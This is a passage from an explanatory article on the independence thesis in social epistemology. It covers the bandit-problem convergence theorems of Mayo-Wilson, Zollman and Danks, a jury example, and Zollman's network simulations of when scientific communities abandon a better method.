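# Whether individual epistemic norms serve group epistemic goals: the independence thesis

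## What the independence thesis says

The independence thesis is a claim in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that asks how people can best pursue the truth with the help of others, or in spite of them. It holds that rational individuals can form an epistemically bad group, meaning one that is poor at reaching the truth, and that irrational individuals can form an epistemically good one. On this view, having members who reason and inquire well is neither sufficient nor necessary for a group to be good at finding the truth.

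Modern philosophers were slow to consider the matter because they long studied mostly the single thinker, and a rule that served such a thinker could easily pass as a good rule for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* entry traces this focus on the individual to Descartes, who wanted to discern the truth by reasoning about his own ideas, and to Locke, who thought that holding other people's opinions did not amount to knowledge. The Royal Society of London adopted a motto that means roughly "take no one's word for it".

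A small medical case shows how that can go wrong. Five doctors treat the same disease. Treatment A is old, and its long record shows that it cures half of the patients. Treatment B is new and in fact cures 60%, though nobody knows this yet. The doctors have hopes for B, so each gives it to two patients, and they pool the results: four cures in ten. Nothing odd has happened. A treatment that cures 60% of patients in the long run will cure four or fewer out of ten about one time in six. But B now looks worse than A, and every doctor goes back to A, since each wants to give the next patient whatever has worked best so far. From then on no results on B come in, and no amount of experience with A can correct the mistake. The community has lost the better treatment although each of its members acted sensibly. (The success rates and the unlucky run come from O'Connor and Weatherall (2019), in *False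 Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*.)

Suppose a sixth doctor joins them, who disregards the pooled record and keeps prescribing B because she is fond of it. On the evidence she has, B is the inferior treatment. After a few hundred patients, though, her cure rate will very probably be near 60%, and the other five, who read her results, will switch to B. Her bad reasoning thus leads five doctors who reason well to the better treatment.

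### The concepts behind the example

The doctors face what economists and statisticians call a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In a bandit problem, someone must choose repeatedly among options with unknown success rates, and learns about an option only when somebody tries it. Each choice therefore produces both an immediate result and information that may improve later choices. The option that looks best today may not be the one from which the community would learn most.

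Many models of such problems assume that people revise their opinions by Bayesian updating. A person holds a credence in a hypothesis, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly she believes it, and changes it in the light of evidence by Bayes' rule:

new credence = (old credence × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (overall probability of the evidence)

Suppose one of the doctors considers only two possibilities, that B cures 60% of patients and that it cures 40%, and starts with a credence of 0.6 in the first. Four cures in ten are more likely if the true rate is 40%, by a ratio of 9 to 4. If she updates correctly, her credence that B is the better treatment becomes (0.6 × 4) ÷ (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9), which is 0.4, so she switches from favouring B to favouring A.

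An epistemic network is a set of inquirers with links that show who sees whose results. In the opening case all five doctors see all ten results, which makes the network complete. If the doctors instead form a ring, each sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours, so she judges B on six patients instead of ten. Some of them may then see a good record for B and keep using it. The economists Bala and Goyal introduced models of this kind in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied them to scientific communities from 2007.

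The prisoner's dilemma is a long-standing example from game theory of sensible individuals who do badly together. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
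| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 therefore does better by defecting either way, and so does Player 2, so two rational players who meet once end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is any situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had chosen otherwise.

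Evidence can create such a dilemma because it is useful to people who did nothing to produce it. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, develop a version in which people announce their opinions one after another. Someone who reports what her own evidence suggests, instead of going along with the earlier speakers, makes herself a little less accurate and the later speakers more accurate. The doctors' case is only partly similar. A doctor who tried B once more would accept what she expects to be a worse result in order to produce information that all of them could use. But the five have no conflicting interests, and none of them is holding back something that she knows would help. They could all care only about curing patients everywhere and still abandon B, if none of them considered what they might learn from another trial.

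### Where the idea came from

The idea that private faults may serve the public is much older than social epistemology. Bernard Mandeville argued in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) that greed and vanity keep a nation prosperous, and writers on group inquiry have borrowed his name for intellectual faults that help a group. In the twentieth century, the philosophers of science Karl Popper, Paul Feyerabend, David Hull and Thomas Kuhn (in his work on theory choice) all saw some use in scientists who refuse to give up a favoured theory when the evidence turns against it, since a community can drop a good theory too soon.

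Michael Bishop came close to the present thesis in *The Autonomy of Social Epistemology* (2005). He argued that the principles of individual and social rationality sometimes recommend contradictory beliefs when applied to the same evidence. He relied mainly on statistical prediction rules, which are formulas that turn a few recorded facts about a case into a forecast. According to the summary in Solomon's *Guest Editor's Introduction* (2005), these rules outperform experts even when they use the experts' own criteria, and even when the experts have the rule in front of them. A striking detail or a recent experience tempts experts to depart from the rule, which usually makes their forecasts worse. Bishop concluded that institutions should apply the rules, because even individuals with the best intentions will not stick to them. He also inferred that some knowledge is essentially social, because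 the social principles may support a true belief that the individual ones do not.

In the doctors' case, the divergence is between the quality of their conduct and the quality of the outcome. The independence thesis does not require two sets of principles that give contrary verdicts. Nobody who sees four cures in ten has grounds to believe that B is better, whether they judge as a private doctor or on behalf of the profession. In *The Independence Thesis* (2011), Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks acknowledged Bishop's claim, judged that it differed from theirs and chose the name now in use. They also warned that the name covers many claims, some true and some false, because "good" can mean several things for both individuals and groups.

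### Which norm and which goal

An epistemic norm is a rule for forming beliefs or conducting inquiry. One candidate is accuracy, which means holding beliefs that are true or as close to the truth as possible. Another is to believe what one's total evidence supports. Rich and Liu connect the two by treating a person as rational when she updates on everything she knows, so that her beliefs are as accurate as she can expect them to be. A third norm is to choose by methods that would reliably lead to the best option over time. One can also evaluate a person's character, valuing intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness over stubbornness.

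The five doctors meet some of these norms but not others. They follow their total evidence and are open-minded, yet they end with a false belief about B. But their method is not reliable. As Mayo-Wilson and colleagues point out, somebody who always picks the option with the best record so far can abandon the better one by bad luck even when she works alone. So the opening case supports the first half of the thesis if the norm is to follow the evidence, but not if the norm is to use a reliable method, since the doctors were already breaking that norm as individuals. Showing a divergence for reliability requires a method that works for a person in isolation and fails when a whole community adopts it.

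Group epistemic goals vary at least as much. A community may want all its members to find the truth, or a majority of them, or at least one. While the sixth doctor is the only one with her results, the group has met only the last of these goals. One correct member may be enough when the others can recognise a solution once they see it, whereas a jury needs a majority. Fallis, in *Collective epistemic goals*, adds that people sometimes want the group itself, and not just its members, to hold true beliefs, and that collective goals can conflict. He thinks only practical considerations can settle such conflicts.

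Speed is a further goal, and it can conflict with accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes a simulation by Igor Douven in which members of some communities move towards the opinions of those who disagree with them, while members of others stand firm. When the data were noisy, the firm communities came moderately near the truth quite quickly and then stopped improving. The accommodating ones took longer but ended up closer, so which kind did better depends on when an answer was needed.

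A majority can become less reliable when its individual voters become more reliable, even if the evidence and the voting rule stay the same. *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability* (Daoust 2022) describes three jurors who vote without discussion on five defendants, all of them guilty. One juror, Melania, learns that her odd way of reasoning usually gives wrong answers and adopts a better one.

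| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | 60% |
| Harry | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | 60% |
| Melania, old method | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 40% |
| **Majority, old method** | wrong | right | right | right | right | **80%** |
| Melania, new method | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 60% |
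| **Majority, new method** | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | **60%** |

With her old method, Melania was right in exactly the cases where William and Harry disagreed, so both of her correct votes decided the verdict. Her new method makes her right in two more cases, but the others outvote her in one and would have got the other right without her. It also makes her wrong in a case where the jury needed her vote. Daoust chose the five cases to make the point and cautions that such tables can mislead, but his general formulas give the same kind of result. In one of his examples, a jury of five that includes two members who are right only 38% of the time reaches the correct verdict in about 91% of cases. Replacing those two with jurors like the other three, who are right about 82% of the time, lowers the jury's accuracy to about 82.5%. The change is an improvement if the goal is for each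 juror to be right as often as possible, but it does harm if the goal is correct verdicts.

### Possible, common, or a reason to change the norms

People who accept the thesis may hold stronger or weaker versions of it. The most cautious version is that, for a stated norm and a stated goal, there is at least one coherent situation in which following the norm does not serve the goal. A mathematical proof can establish this, as the 2011 theorems do, and so can a computer simulation of a community whose members follow simple rules. Philosophers call the result a proof of concept or, when the simulation shows how some phenomenon could come about, a "how-possibly" explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a model can do this without being tested against data.

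The claim that divergence is common is about actual clinics and laboratories, so a single model does little to prove it. The result should also hold when the model's assumptions change, and experiments and historical cases should fit it. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, re-examined models in which communities did better with fewer links between their members and found that the benefit did not hold up across changes in parameter values. A possible historical example is E. D. Palmer's 1954 study, which examined tissue from more than 1,000 stomachs and found no bacteria. A generation of researchers then neglected the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. O'Connor and Weatherall think that this was "arguably" a case of misleading evidence spreading too widely, though one episode cannot show how often this happens.

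The first half of the thesis is easier to believe as a description of real life than the second. Rich and Liu find the first half unsurprising, because many people acting separately have no particular tendency to produce what is best for all of them. Male elk, similarly, have evolved antlers so large that they hamper escape from predators, because large antlers win mates. The second half calls for more suspicion, since it would be quite a coincidence if people's errors regularly benefited their group. Where a group does well, Rich and Liu would first look for a sense in which its members were behaving reasonably.

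The boldest claim is that individual norms ought to change, so that doctors, for example, should learn to be a little dogmatic. Defending it requires evidence that the change would help the community in question, not just that divergence is common. General rules about what helps are scarce. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that there is no unequivocal answer even to whether more connections are good or bad for reliable belief. One would also have to show that the norm is the right thing to change, since a hospital could instead pay for a larger trial of B and leave its doctors free to follow the evidence. Whether the sixth doctor's usefulness to her colleagues gives her any reason to believe in B is a question of value, which no simulation can answer. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues draw the much more modest practical conclusion that philosophers who recommend a method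 to working scientists because it suits an isolated inquirer must also argue that it suits a community.

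## Proofs that individual and group convergence can come apart

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues ask for a separate argument about communities because they proved in 2011 that a method can succeed for a person working alone and still fail for two people who use it together. They also proved that methods which fail everyone who works alone can succeed in a group. A method succeeds for a person if she converges, meaning that her chance of choosing a best option approaches one as inquiry continues. The five doctors' habit of choosing whatever has worked best so far fails this standard even for one person, so the first proof needs a method that meets it.

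### The model

The model is a bandit problem that several people face at once. It consists of a set of possible states of the world, a finite set of actions, a set of outcomes, and the probability of each outcome given an action and a state. Outcomes are non-negative numbers, and higher numbers are better. An action is optimal in a state if no other action has a higher average outcome in that state. The actual state never changes, and nobody knows which one it is.

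*Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks 2013), a follow-up to the 2011 paper, gives an example with two doctors and two treatments. In one state of the world, Treatment 1 cures 70% of patients and Treatment 2 cures 10%. In the other state, the rates are reversed. A cure counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The 2011 paper uses an example from psychology, in which the actions are attempts to verify rival theories of how people represent concepts, and the outcome is the quality of the resulting research.

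A history is a record of the actions people have taken and the outcomes they obtained. A method assigns a probability to each action a person might choose next, given the history she has seen. Suppose both doctors begin with Treatment 1, which is the better one, and each repeats a treatment after a cure and switches after a failure. In one possible history, the first doctor has a cure and then a failure with Treatment 1, while the second fails with Treatment 1 and then with Treatment 2. The probability of this history is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.057. (The manuscript gives 0.1323, which is an arithmetic error.) If the doctors switched only after cures, this history could not occur.

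In an epistemic network, each person sees her own results and those of her neighbours. The links run both ways and never change, and the network is connected, so a chain of neighbours joins any two people. Nobody passes on other people's results, so a distant colleague can influence someone only by changing what the people between them do.

The theorems don't cover problems that are too easy. A learning problem "poses the problem of induction" if any finite history that occurs could also have occurred in a state with entirely different optimal actions, so that no finite history can settle which action is optimal. It is "difficult" if, in addition, every action in every state has some chance of yielding nothing and some chance of yielding something. The choice between the two treatments meets both conditions, since even a treatment that cures 70% of patients could fail a hundred patients in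 a row.

### Four standards of success

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues judge either a single method or a collection of methods, and they judge it either without outsiders or in any company.

| | No outsiders | Any company |
|---|---|---|
| **One method** | convergent in isolation | universally convergent |
| **A collection of methods** | convergent as an isolated group | group universally convergent |

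A method is convergent in isolation if a person who uses it alone converges, whatever the state of the world. One such method is to usually choose the option with the best record, but to pick an option at random with a probability that shrinks slowly over the rounds. Computer scientists call this type of method "decreasing epsilon-greedy", where epsilon is the probability of a random pick.

A collection of methods is convergent as an isolated group if everyone converges in every connected network, whatever its size or shape, where members use only methods from the collection and each method has at least one user. The collection may contain just one method.

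Scientists can rarely choose all their colleagues, some of whom may have other aims or poor methods. A method is universally convergent if a person who uses it converges in any network, whatever the others do. A collection of methods is group universally convergent if all its users converge even when they are part of a larger network, provided that each method has at least one user and that chains of fellow users connect them.

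A group succeeds by these standards only if every member succeeds. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a formal study of agency, notes that in this approach the group itself has no actions to choose. The theorems therefore concern one group epistemic goal, that all members find a best option, and do not cover communities that need only a correct majority or a single discoverer.

### Two learners who settle too soon

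According to Theorem 1, every difficult learning problem has methods that are convergent in isolation but not convergent as an isolated group, even when everyone uses the same method. The proof uses a method in which a person experiments in round *n* with probability 1/*n*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of people whose results she sees, counting herself. When she experiments, she tries an option that does not have the best record. Otherwise she chooses the option with the best record.

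A person who works alone sees only her own results, so *k* is 1 and she experiments with probability 1/*n*. These probabilities shrink towards zero, but their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit. (The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.) By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, she will therefore try each option infinitely often, so her estimates of all the options approach their true values by the law of large numbers. Since she also experiments more and more rarely, her chance of choosing a best option approaches one.

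Two people who see each other's results each experiment with probability 1/*n*² in round *n*. Each person's expected number of experiments is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which is less than 1.65, and the terms after round ten add up to less than 0.1. Most such learners never experiment after the tenth round.

Suppose there are two options and the first ten rounds go badly. The better option has failed every time somebody tried it, while its rival has paid at least once. The rival's average will now always be above zero, and the better option's average will stay at zero unless somebody tries it again. The chance that one of the two learners never does so is

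(1 − 1/11²) × (1 − 1/12²) × (1 − 1/13²) × …

Each factor 1 − 1/*n*² equals (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1) ÷ *n*², so almost all the terms cancel and the product is 10/11. The two experiment independently, so the chance that neither ever returns to the better option is (10/11)², or about 0.83. With more than two options the chance is at least as high, because some experiments go to other inferior options. For the lone learner after the same unlucky start, the product is 10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 and so on. After round *N* it equals 10/*N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows, so she is certain to return to the better option.

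The figure of 0.83 applies only after a bad start, and bad starts may be rare. If each doctor tosses a coin to choose her first treatment from the two that cure 70% and 10%, there is about a 0.4% chance that they try different treatments, the better one fails, the worse one works, and neither doctor ever tries the better one again. Any chance above zero is enough for the theorem, because a pair that fails in 0.4% of cases cannot have a probability of success that approaches one. More links make recovery harder. If five doctors all see each other's results, each experiments with probability 1/*n*⁵, and after ten unlucky rounds the chance that any of them ever tries the better treatment again is about one in ten thousand.

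A method that is reliable for one person thus becomes unreliable for two. The 2011 proof does not show that the method is the best one for a person working alone, because convergence in isolation is only a minimal requirement. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) overstates the result when it describes the proof as concerning rules of exploration that are "ideal for the individual, but not the group".

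### Learners who need each other

Theorem 2 supports the second half of the thesis by showing that, in any problem that poses the problem of induction, some collections of methods converge as an isolated group although none of the methods converges in isolation. The example is a group of preferred-action learners, each of whom has a favourite option. A learner chooses her favourite whenever it has the best record or ties for the best. When another option has a better record, she chooses her favourite in round *n* with probability 1/*n* and otherwise chooses the option with the better record.

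A doctor who works alone and favours Treatment 2 never learns how well any other treatment works. She starts with Treatment 2 because neither treatment has a record yet. Failures count as zero, and so does the record of a treatment that nobody has tried, so her favourite is always at least tied for best. If Treatment 1 is better, she will cure 10% of her patients for the rest of her career when she could have cured 70%.

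Now suppose the doctor and a colleague who favours Treatment 1 can see each other's results. If Treatment 1 starts badly, the colleague may use Treatment 2 for a while, but she still returns to Treatment 1 with a probability of at least 1/*n*. These probabilities add up to infinity, so she keeps testing Treatment 1 for ever and its record approaches 70%. The first doctor keeps testing Treatment 2 in the same way, and its record approaches 10%. Each doctor's probability of prescribing Treatment 1 therefore approaches one. In a larger network, their neighbours learn from these results, then the neighbours' neighbours, and so on until everyone has converged.

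Mayo-Wilson and colleagues take the result to support Popper and others who saw some use in scientists' reluctance to give up a favoured theory. The result requires only mild reluctance. The sixth doctor in the opening case ignored the pooled record altogether, whereas a preferred-action learner follows it nearly all the time but keeps coming back to her favourite. But every option needs at least one advocate, so a field with twenty rival theories needs at least twenty members, and if nobody favours the best theory, the community may never test it.

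The theorem does not explain how a real community would come to have such a convenient mix of favourites, and lucky coincidences of this kind make Rich and Liu suspicious of the second half. One might also doubt that preferred-action learners are irrational, since someone can work on a favourite theory without believing it, but their method does fail by the standard of convergence in isolation.

### What happens among outsiders

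The groups in Theorems 1 and 2 contain no outsiders. Theorem 3 shows that outsiders can prevent convergence. Some methods are convergent in isolation but not universally convergent, and some collections of methods are convergent as an isolated group but not group universally convergent. The theorem covers problems that pose the problem of induction and in which every payoff lies between two positive numbers.

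The example is reinforcement learning, in the game-theoretic sense. A reinforcement learner gives each option a positive starting weight and chooses each with a probability proportional to its weight. If two options have weights 3 and 5, she picks them with probabilities 3/8 and 5/8. After each round, she adds to each option's weight the payoffs that she and her neighbours just got from it. The economist Alan Beggs proved in 2005 that a reinforcement learner who works alone converges. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues adapted his proof to show that groups made up entirely of reinforcement learners converge too.

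Outsiders can mislead the learners even if they report only true results. Each learner's rule adds up payoffs where it should average them, so a poor option that many people use can outweigh a good one that few use. Suppose a failed treatment counts as 1 and a cure as 2. The learners stand in a row, so each sees the results of at most three people, including herself. Every learner also sees the results of seven outsiders who always prescribe an inferior treatment. That treatment gains at least 7 units of weight in each round, while all the other treatments together gain at most 6. In the long run, each learner therefore chooses the inferior treatment more than half the time.

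Trusting her neighbours less does not help the learner much. In the 2013 paper, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues let a learner multiply each person's payoffs by a fixed degree of trust. Suppose she places 90% of her trust in her own results and 10% in her neighbours', and all her neighbours choose the inferior option. Their results add at least 0.1 to that option's weight each round, while her own add at most 1.8 to the weight of other options. She will therefore keep choosing the inferior option at least about 5% of the time, indefinitely. The 2013 paper does not cover learners who revise their trust as they discover who is reliable.

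Theorem 4, by contrast, shows that if every method in a collection is universally convergent, the collection is group universally convergent. The proof takes one line, since someone who converges whatever her colleagues do also converges when their methods are universally convergent too. This partly vindicates individual epistemic norms, because showing that a method works for a person whatever her colleagues do is enough to show that a whole community can use it and converge.

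Such methods exist. The crudest is to use any method that is convergent in isolation and ignore one's neighbours, which shows that a community can meet even this standard without learning anything from one another. A better one uses upper confidence bounds. In the version that Kolla, Jagannathan and Gopalan (2016), in *Collaborative Learning of Stochastic Bandits over a Social Network*, apply to networks, a person chooses the option with the highest score, where

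score = average payoff so far + √(2 × ln *t* ÷ *m*)

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far, ln is the natural logarithm, and *m* is the number of trials of that option that she has seen. The second term is a bonus that is larger for options with fewer trials. Suppose someone working alone has completed 100 rounds, and one treatment has failed in all five of its trials while another has cured 60% of 95 patients. The first treatment scores 0 + 1.36 = 1.36 and the second scores 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91, so she tries the first one again. A treatment's bonus shrinks only when somebody tries it, so no run of bad luck can rule it out permanently. If the five doctors in the opening case had used this rule, they would have gone back to Treatment B.

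Theorem 5 shows that the converse of Theorem 4 is false, because some collections are group universally convergent although none of their methods is universally convergent. Preferred-action learners are again the example. They compare averages rather than totals, so outsiders who stick to a bad option cannot overwhelm the evidence, however many there are, and the learner who prefers the best option keeps supplying results whatever the outsiders do. The 2013 paper adds a simpler mixed group in which one member, unlike any preferred-action learner, uses a universally convergent method, and everyone else imitates their most successful neighbour. An imitator with no neighbours may repeat one bad action forever, but in this group the good choice spreads from the member with the convergent method to all the others.

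The table shows whether meeting the standard in each row guarantees meeting the standard in each column. Entries without a theorem hold because working without outsiders is a special case of working regardless of who else is present.

| | Each method convergent in isolation | Each method universally convergent | Collection convergent as an isolated group | Collection group universally convergent |
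|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each method convergent in isolation** | – | no (Theorem 3) | no (Theorem 1) | no (Theorem 1) |
| **Each method universally convergent** | yes | – | yes (Theorem 4) | yes (Theorem 4) |
| **Collection convergent as an isolated group** | no (Theorem 2) | no (Theorem 2) | – | no (Theorem 3) |
| **Collection group universally convergent** | no (Theorem 5) | no (Theorem 5) | yes | – |

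### Methods that people actually use

To show that this behaviour isn't limited to oddly built methods, the 2013 paper examines six families of methods, most of them familiar from economics, statistics or computer science. Besides epsilon-greedy methods, reinforcement learning and upper confidence bounds, it covers simulated annealing, weighted reinforcement learning and "delta-epsilon" methods. In simulated annealing, a person's chance of switching away from her current option falls over time according to a "cooling schedule". Weighted reinforcement learning is a faster variant of reinforcement learning with some built-in experimentation. Delta-epsilon methods, which include preferred-action learners, combine experiments with a bias towards favourite options.

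| Family | Alone | In a group of the same family | Among any outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | some versions converge | some of those fail | some of those fail |
| Simulated annealing | some versions converge | some of those fail | some of those fail |
| Weighted reinforcement learning | some versions converge | some of those fail | some of those fail |
| Reinforcement learning (payoffs between positive limits) | all versions converge | all versions converge | outsiders can mislead any version |
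| Delta-epsilon | some versions converge | can fail if all members converge alone; can converge if none does | can converge if the favourites cover every option |
| Upper confidence bounds | always converge | always converge | always converge |

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues conclude that for many common strategies, performance alone and performance in networks are "essentially unrelated", but the table supports a weaker claim. Reinforcement learners do well both alone and in networks made up only of reinforcement learners, and upper confidence bound methods do well in every setting. For epsilon-greedy methods, simulated annealing and weighted reinforcement learning, the failures depend on how fast learners stop experimenting when they are in a network, so changing the methods' parameters can remove them.

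Mayo-Wilson and colleagues anticipate the objection that, under those settings, a scientist in the proof of Theorem 1 experiments less because she has more neighbours, which seems strange for a rational person. They reply that a rule about evidence would produce the same behaviour. Let *x* be the number of trials she has seen, including her own, and *y* the number she has carried out herself. Suppose she experiments with probability 1/*n* raised to the power *x*/*y*. This rule doesn't mention her number of neighbours, but if she sees one colleague's results as well as her own, then *x* = 2*y* and she experiments with probability 1/*n*². They add that it is not unreasonable to let one's rate of experiment depend on how much evidence one has.

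The reply is fair, but much depends on how sharply she cuts back. A scientist who experiments with probability 1/*x* also explores less as evidence accumulates, whoever produced it. With one neighbour, her probability in round *n* is 1/(2*n*). These probabilities still sum to infinity, so she keeps trying every option for ever. The same holds for any fixed number of neighbours, so her method is universally convergent. The example in Theorem 1 therefore works only if scientists cut back steeply. It is not enough that they explore somewhat less when they can read each other's results. The 2013 paper itself describes the necessary tuning as very fragile. Whether working scientists cut back that steeply is an empirical question.

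### Action, belief and the shape of the network

All four standards concern what people do, whereas epistemic norms are often about what people should believe. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues defend their choice with the case of a scientist who keeps cycling through all the options. Her estimates improve until she knows which option is best, yet she chooses inferior ones as often as before. A community of such people would look very odd, with physicists still running experiments on Aristotelian assumptions and astronomers still developing models with the Earth at the centre. They note that it would also be unethical to go on testing antiquated medical treatments indefinitely. They argue that good science requires convergence in experimentation as well as in belief.

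This explains why action matters, but not every failure to act well is a failure to believe well. In Theorem 1, the unlucky pair never test the better option again, so their estimate of it remains at zero, and both their choices and their beliefs are wrong. The misled reinforcement learners of Theorem 3 still try every option infinitely often, and anyone who averaged the results they see could work out which option is best, but their rule makes poor use of this evidence. Theorem 1 is therefore the better evidence for a philosopher interested in norms of belief.

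The assumption that links run both ways matters less than it may seem. *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal 1996) allows one agent to observe another without being observed in return. The agents update on the results they see by Bayes' rule, then choose whatever looks best for the next round without considering what they might learn from it. In one example, an infinite number of agents stand in a line. Each sees the agent on either side, and everyone also sees a small "Royal Family". They all begin by favouring a new action that is in fact the best, but an unlucky run of results in the Royal Family can outweigh everyone's local evidence and lead the whole society to settle permanently on the inferior action. Without the Royal Family, the society converges on the best action. The 2013 paper points out that agents like these would not converge alone and that they meet none of the four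 standards. So a group can succeed in one kind of network using methods that fail the four standards, which require success in every connected network.

The argument for Theorem 2 can fail when links are one-way. If nobody can see the results of the one advocate of the best option, her persistence helps only herself. The argument still works if a chain of observation runs from every member to every other, which is how Bala and Goyal define a connected society.

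Real networks also change over time, and real scientists pass on second-hand results. The model also assumes that an action's chance of success stays constant, although a scientist can make a given discovery only once. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues answer that their results would carry over to any richer model, because a model that can represent everything in theirs can also represent the same methods and failures. They are right that the same failures are possible in a richer model, but the failures might not persist in a community whose links keep changing, where a newcomer with fresh results for the neglected option might reach the unlucky pair.

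### How long the long run is

Convergence sets no time limit, so a community that uses the wrong treatment for a million rounds and the right one ever after counts as a success. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that nothing stronger is available in general. Suppose someone estimates how often a fair coin lands heads by the proportion of heads so far. The estimate cannot be exactly one half after an odd number of tosses. It is exactly right about 25% of the time after 10 tosses and about 8% of the time after 100, and this chance keeps falling towards zero. They say that no method can guarantee a high chance of an exactly true belief, or even of an approximately true one when data are limited. They do regard it as necessary for scientific justification that estimates approach the truth as evidence accumulates.

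The coin example shows that we cannot expect exactness, but choosing between two treatments does not require it. If a treatment is known to cure either 70% or 10% of patients, ten trials are enough to tell which, with about 99% reliability. No fixed number of trials can guarantee such reliability if the difference between the options could be arbitrarily small. In many practical problems, people know roughly how large a difference would matter, so a standard with a time limit makes sense for those problems.

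Computer scientists use a measure called regret, which is the total payoff that people lose over a given number of rounds by not choosing the best option every time. The 2013 paper names it as a subject for further work. *Lean From Thy Neighbor* (2017) presents algorithms that are close to the best possible for an individual in a network, whatever her neighbours do. Her regret grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of rounds, if her neighbours explore little, and stays below a fixed limit if they explore enough.

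Kolla and colleagues studied the total regret of a network, meaning the reward its members lose by not always choosing the best option, when each person uses upper confidence bounds or a similar method for her own benefit. Their main example is a star, where one person at the centre exchanges results with everybody else and the others see only her. The person at the centre soon learns from the rest which options are poor and stops trying them, so the others get little help from her and must each test those options themselves. According to the paper's upper bounds, ten isolated people lose about ten times as much in total as one person does while learning, and ten people in a star still lose about nine times as much. Under a policy called "Follow Your Leader", which uses the centre as a hub for everyone's information, the total falls by a factor of ten.

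These self-interested learners satisfy Theorem 4, since upper confidence bounds converge whatever group the learner belongs to. They all find the best option eventually, but they waste most of what they could have learned from one another. Theorem 4 therefore vindicates individual norms only on whether a community finds the best option, not on how much it loses during the search. Following a leader is useless advice for somebody who works alone, so what works well for an individual can differ from what works well for a group over limited periods too. To study communities that must decide within a few hundred or a few thousand rounds, philosophers have relied mainly on computer simulations.

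## Sharing evidence and settling on a theory too early

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) used such simulations to study how widely scientists should circulate their results. In his model, each scientist works with whichever of two methods she thinks is better and updates by Bayes' rule on every result she sees. A community is more likely to settle on the better method when its members see fewer of one another's results.

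### Zollman's model

The scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. They know the new method's two possible success rates but not which is true. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, the old method in the original simulations succeeds 50% of the time and the new one either 50.1% or 49.9%. The new method is in fact better, and each scientist starts with a random credence that it is.

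In each round, every scientist with a credence above one half uses the new method 1,000 times, and the rest use the old one. They all then update on their own results and their neighbours'. Results from the old method don't change anyone's credence, because its success rate is the same whichever hypothesis is true. A run fails when everybody has gone back to the old method, as the five doctors did, and succeeds when every credence has passed 0.9999.

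The difference between the methods is tiny compared with the noise. Although the new method is better, about 46% of its batches of 1,000 trials contain fewer than 500 successes. A scientist with a credence of 0.52 who sees a single batch with 485 successes lowers it to 0.49 and returns to the old method. Raising a credence from 0.5 to 0.9999 takes more than a million trials on average.

### An unlucky start in two networks

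Zollman introduces the model with a smaller case. Four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one. C and D, whose credences are above 0.5, try it. The new treatment is better, but both get a disappointing result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance that both get such a result is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

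If all four see both results, each multiplies her odds by 4/9. Nobody then has a credence above one half, so the group permanently abandons the better treatment.

If the researchers instead sit in a ring in the order A, C, B, D, then C and D are not neighbours. A and B still see both results, but C and D each see only their own.

| | Credence at the start | After the bad results, everyone linked | After the bad results, ring |
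|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the ring, D carries on. If her next trial also goes badly, which has a probability of 0.4, she gives up and the ring fails too. If it goes well, she is back at 0.66. Once she has three more good results than bad ones, B will join her, and A will follow after one more. The chance that D's bad results never outnumber her good ones from here on is one in three. The ring therefore finds the better treatment at least a third of the time after this start, from which the fully linked group cannot recover.

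The outcome depends on who sits next to whom. Four people can form three different rings, and in the other two C and D are neighbours, so each sees both results and the treatment falls out of use as before. A ring helps only when it happens to keep the bad results from someone who is still using the new treatment.

D's belief is better informed in the fully linked group than in the ring, since it rests on twice as much relevant evidence. Anyone who advises her to take account of all the evidence she can get must approve of that belief, yet the group does worse because she holds it. The case therefore supports the first half of the independence thesis, but not the second, because nobody in the ring reasons badly; they only have less evidence. Zollman counted it as an advantage of his proposal that it doesn't require bad reasoning, unlike schemes that reward scientists for working on theories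 they believe to be wrong.

The four researchers can get stuck on the old treatment only because they have to produce their own evidence. If results on the new treatment kept arriving from elsewhere, or if work on the old treatment also provided evidence about the new one, they could discover their mistake.

### How often and how fast the networks succeed

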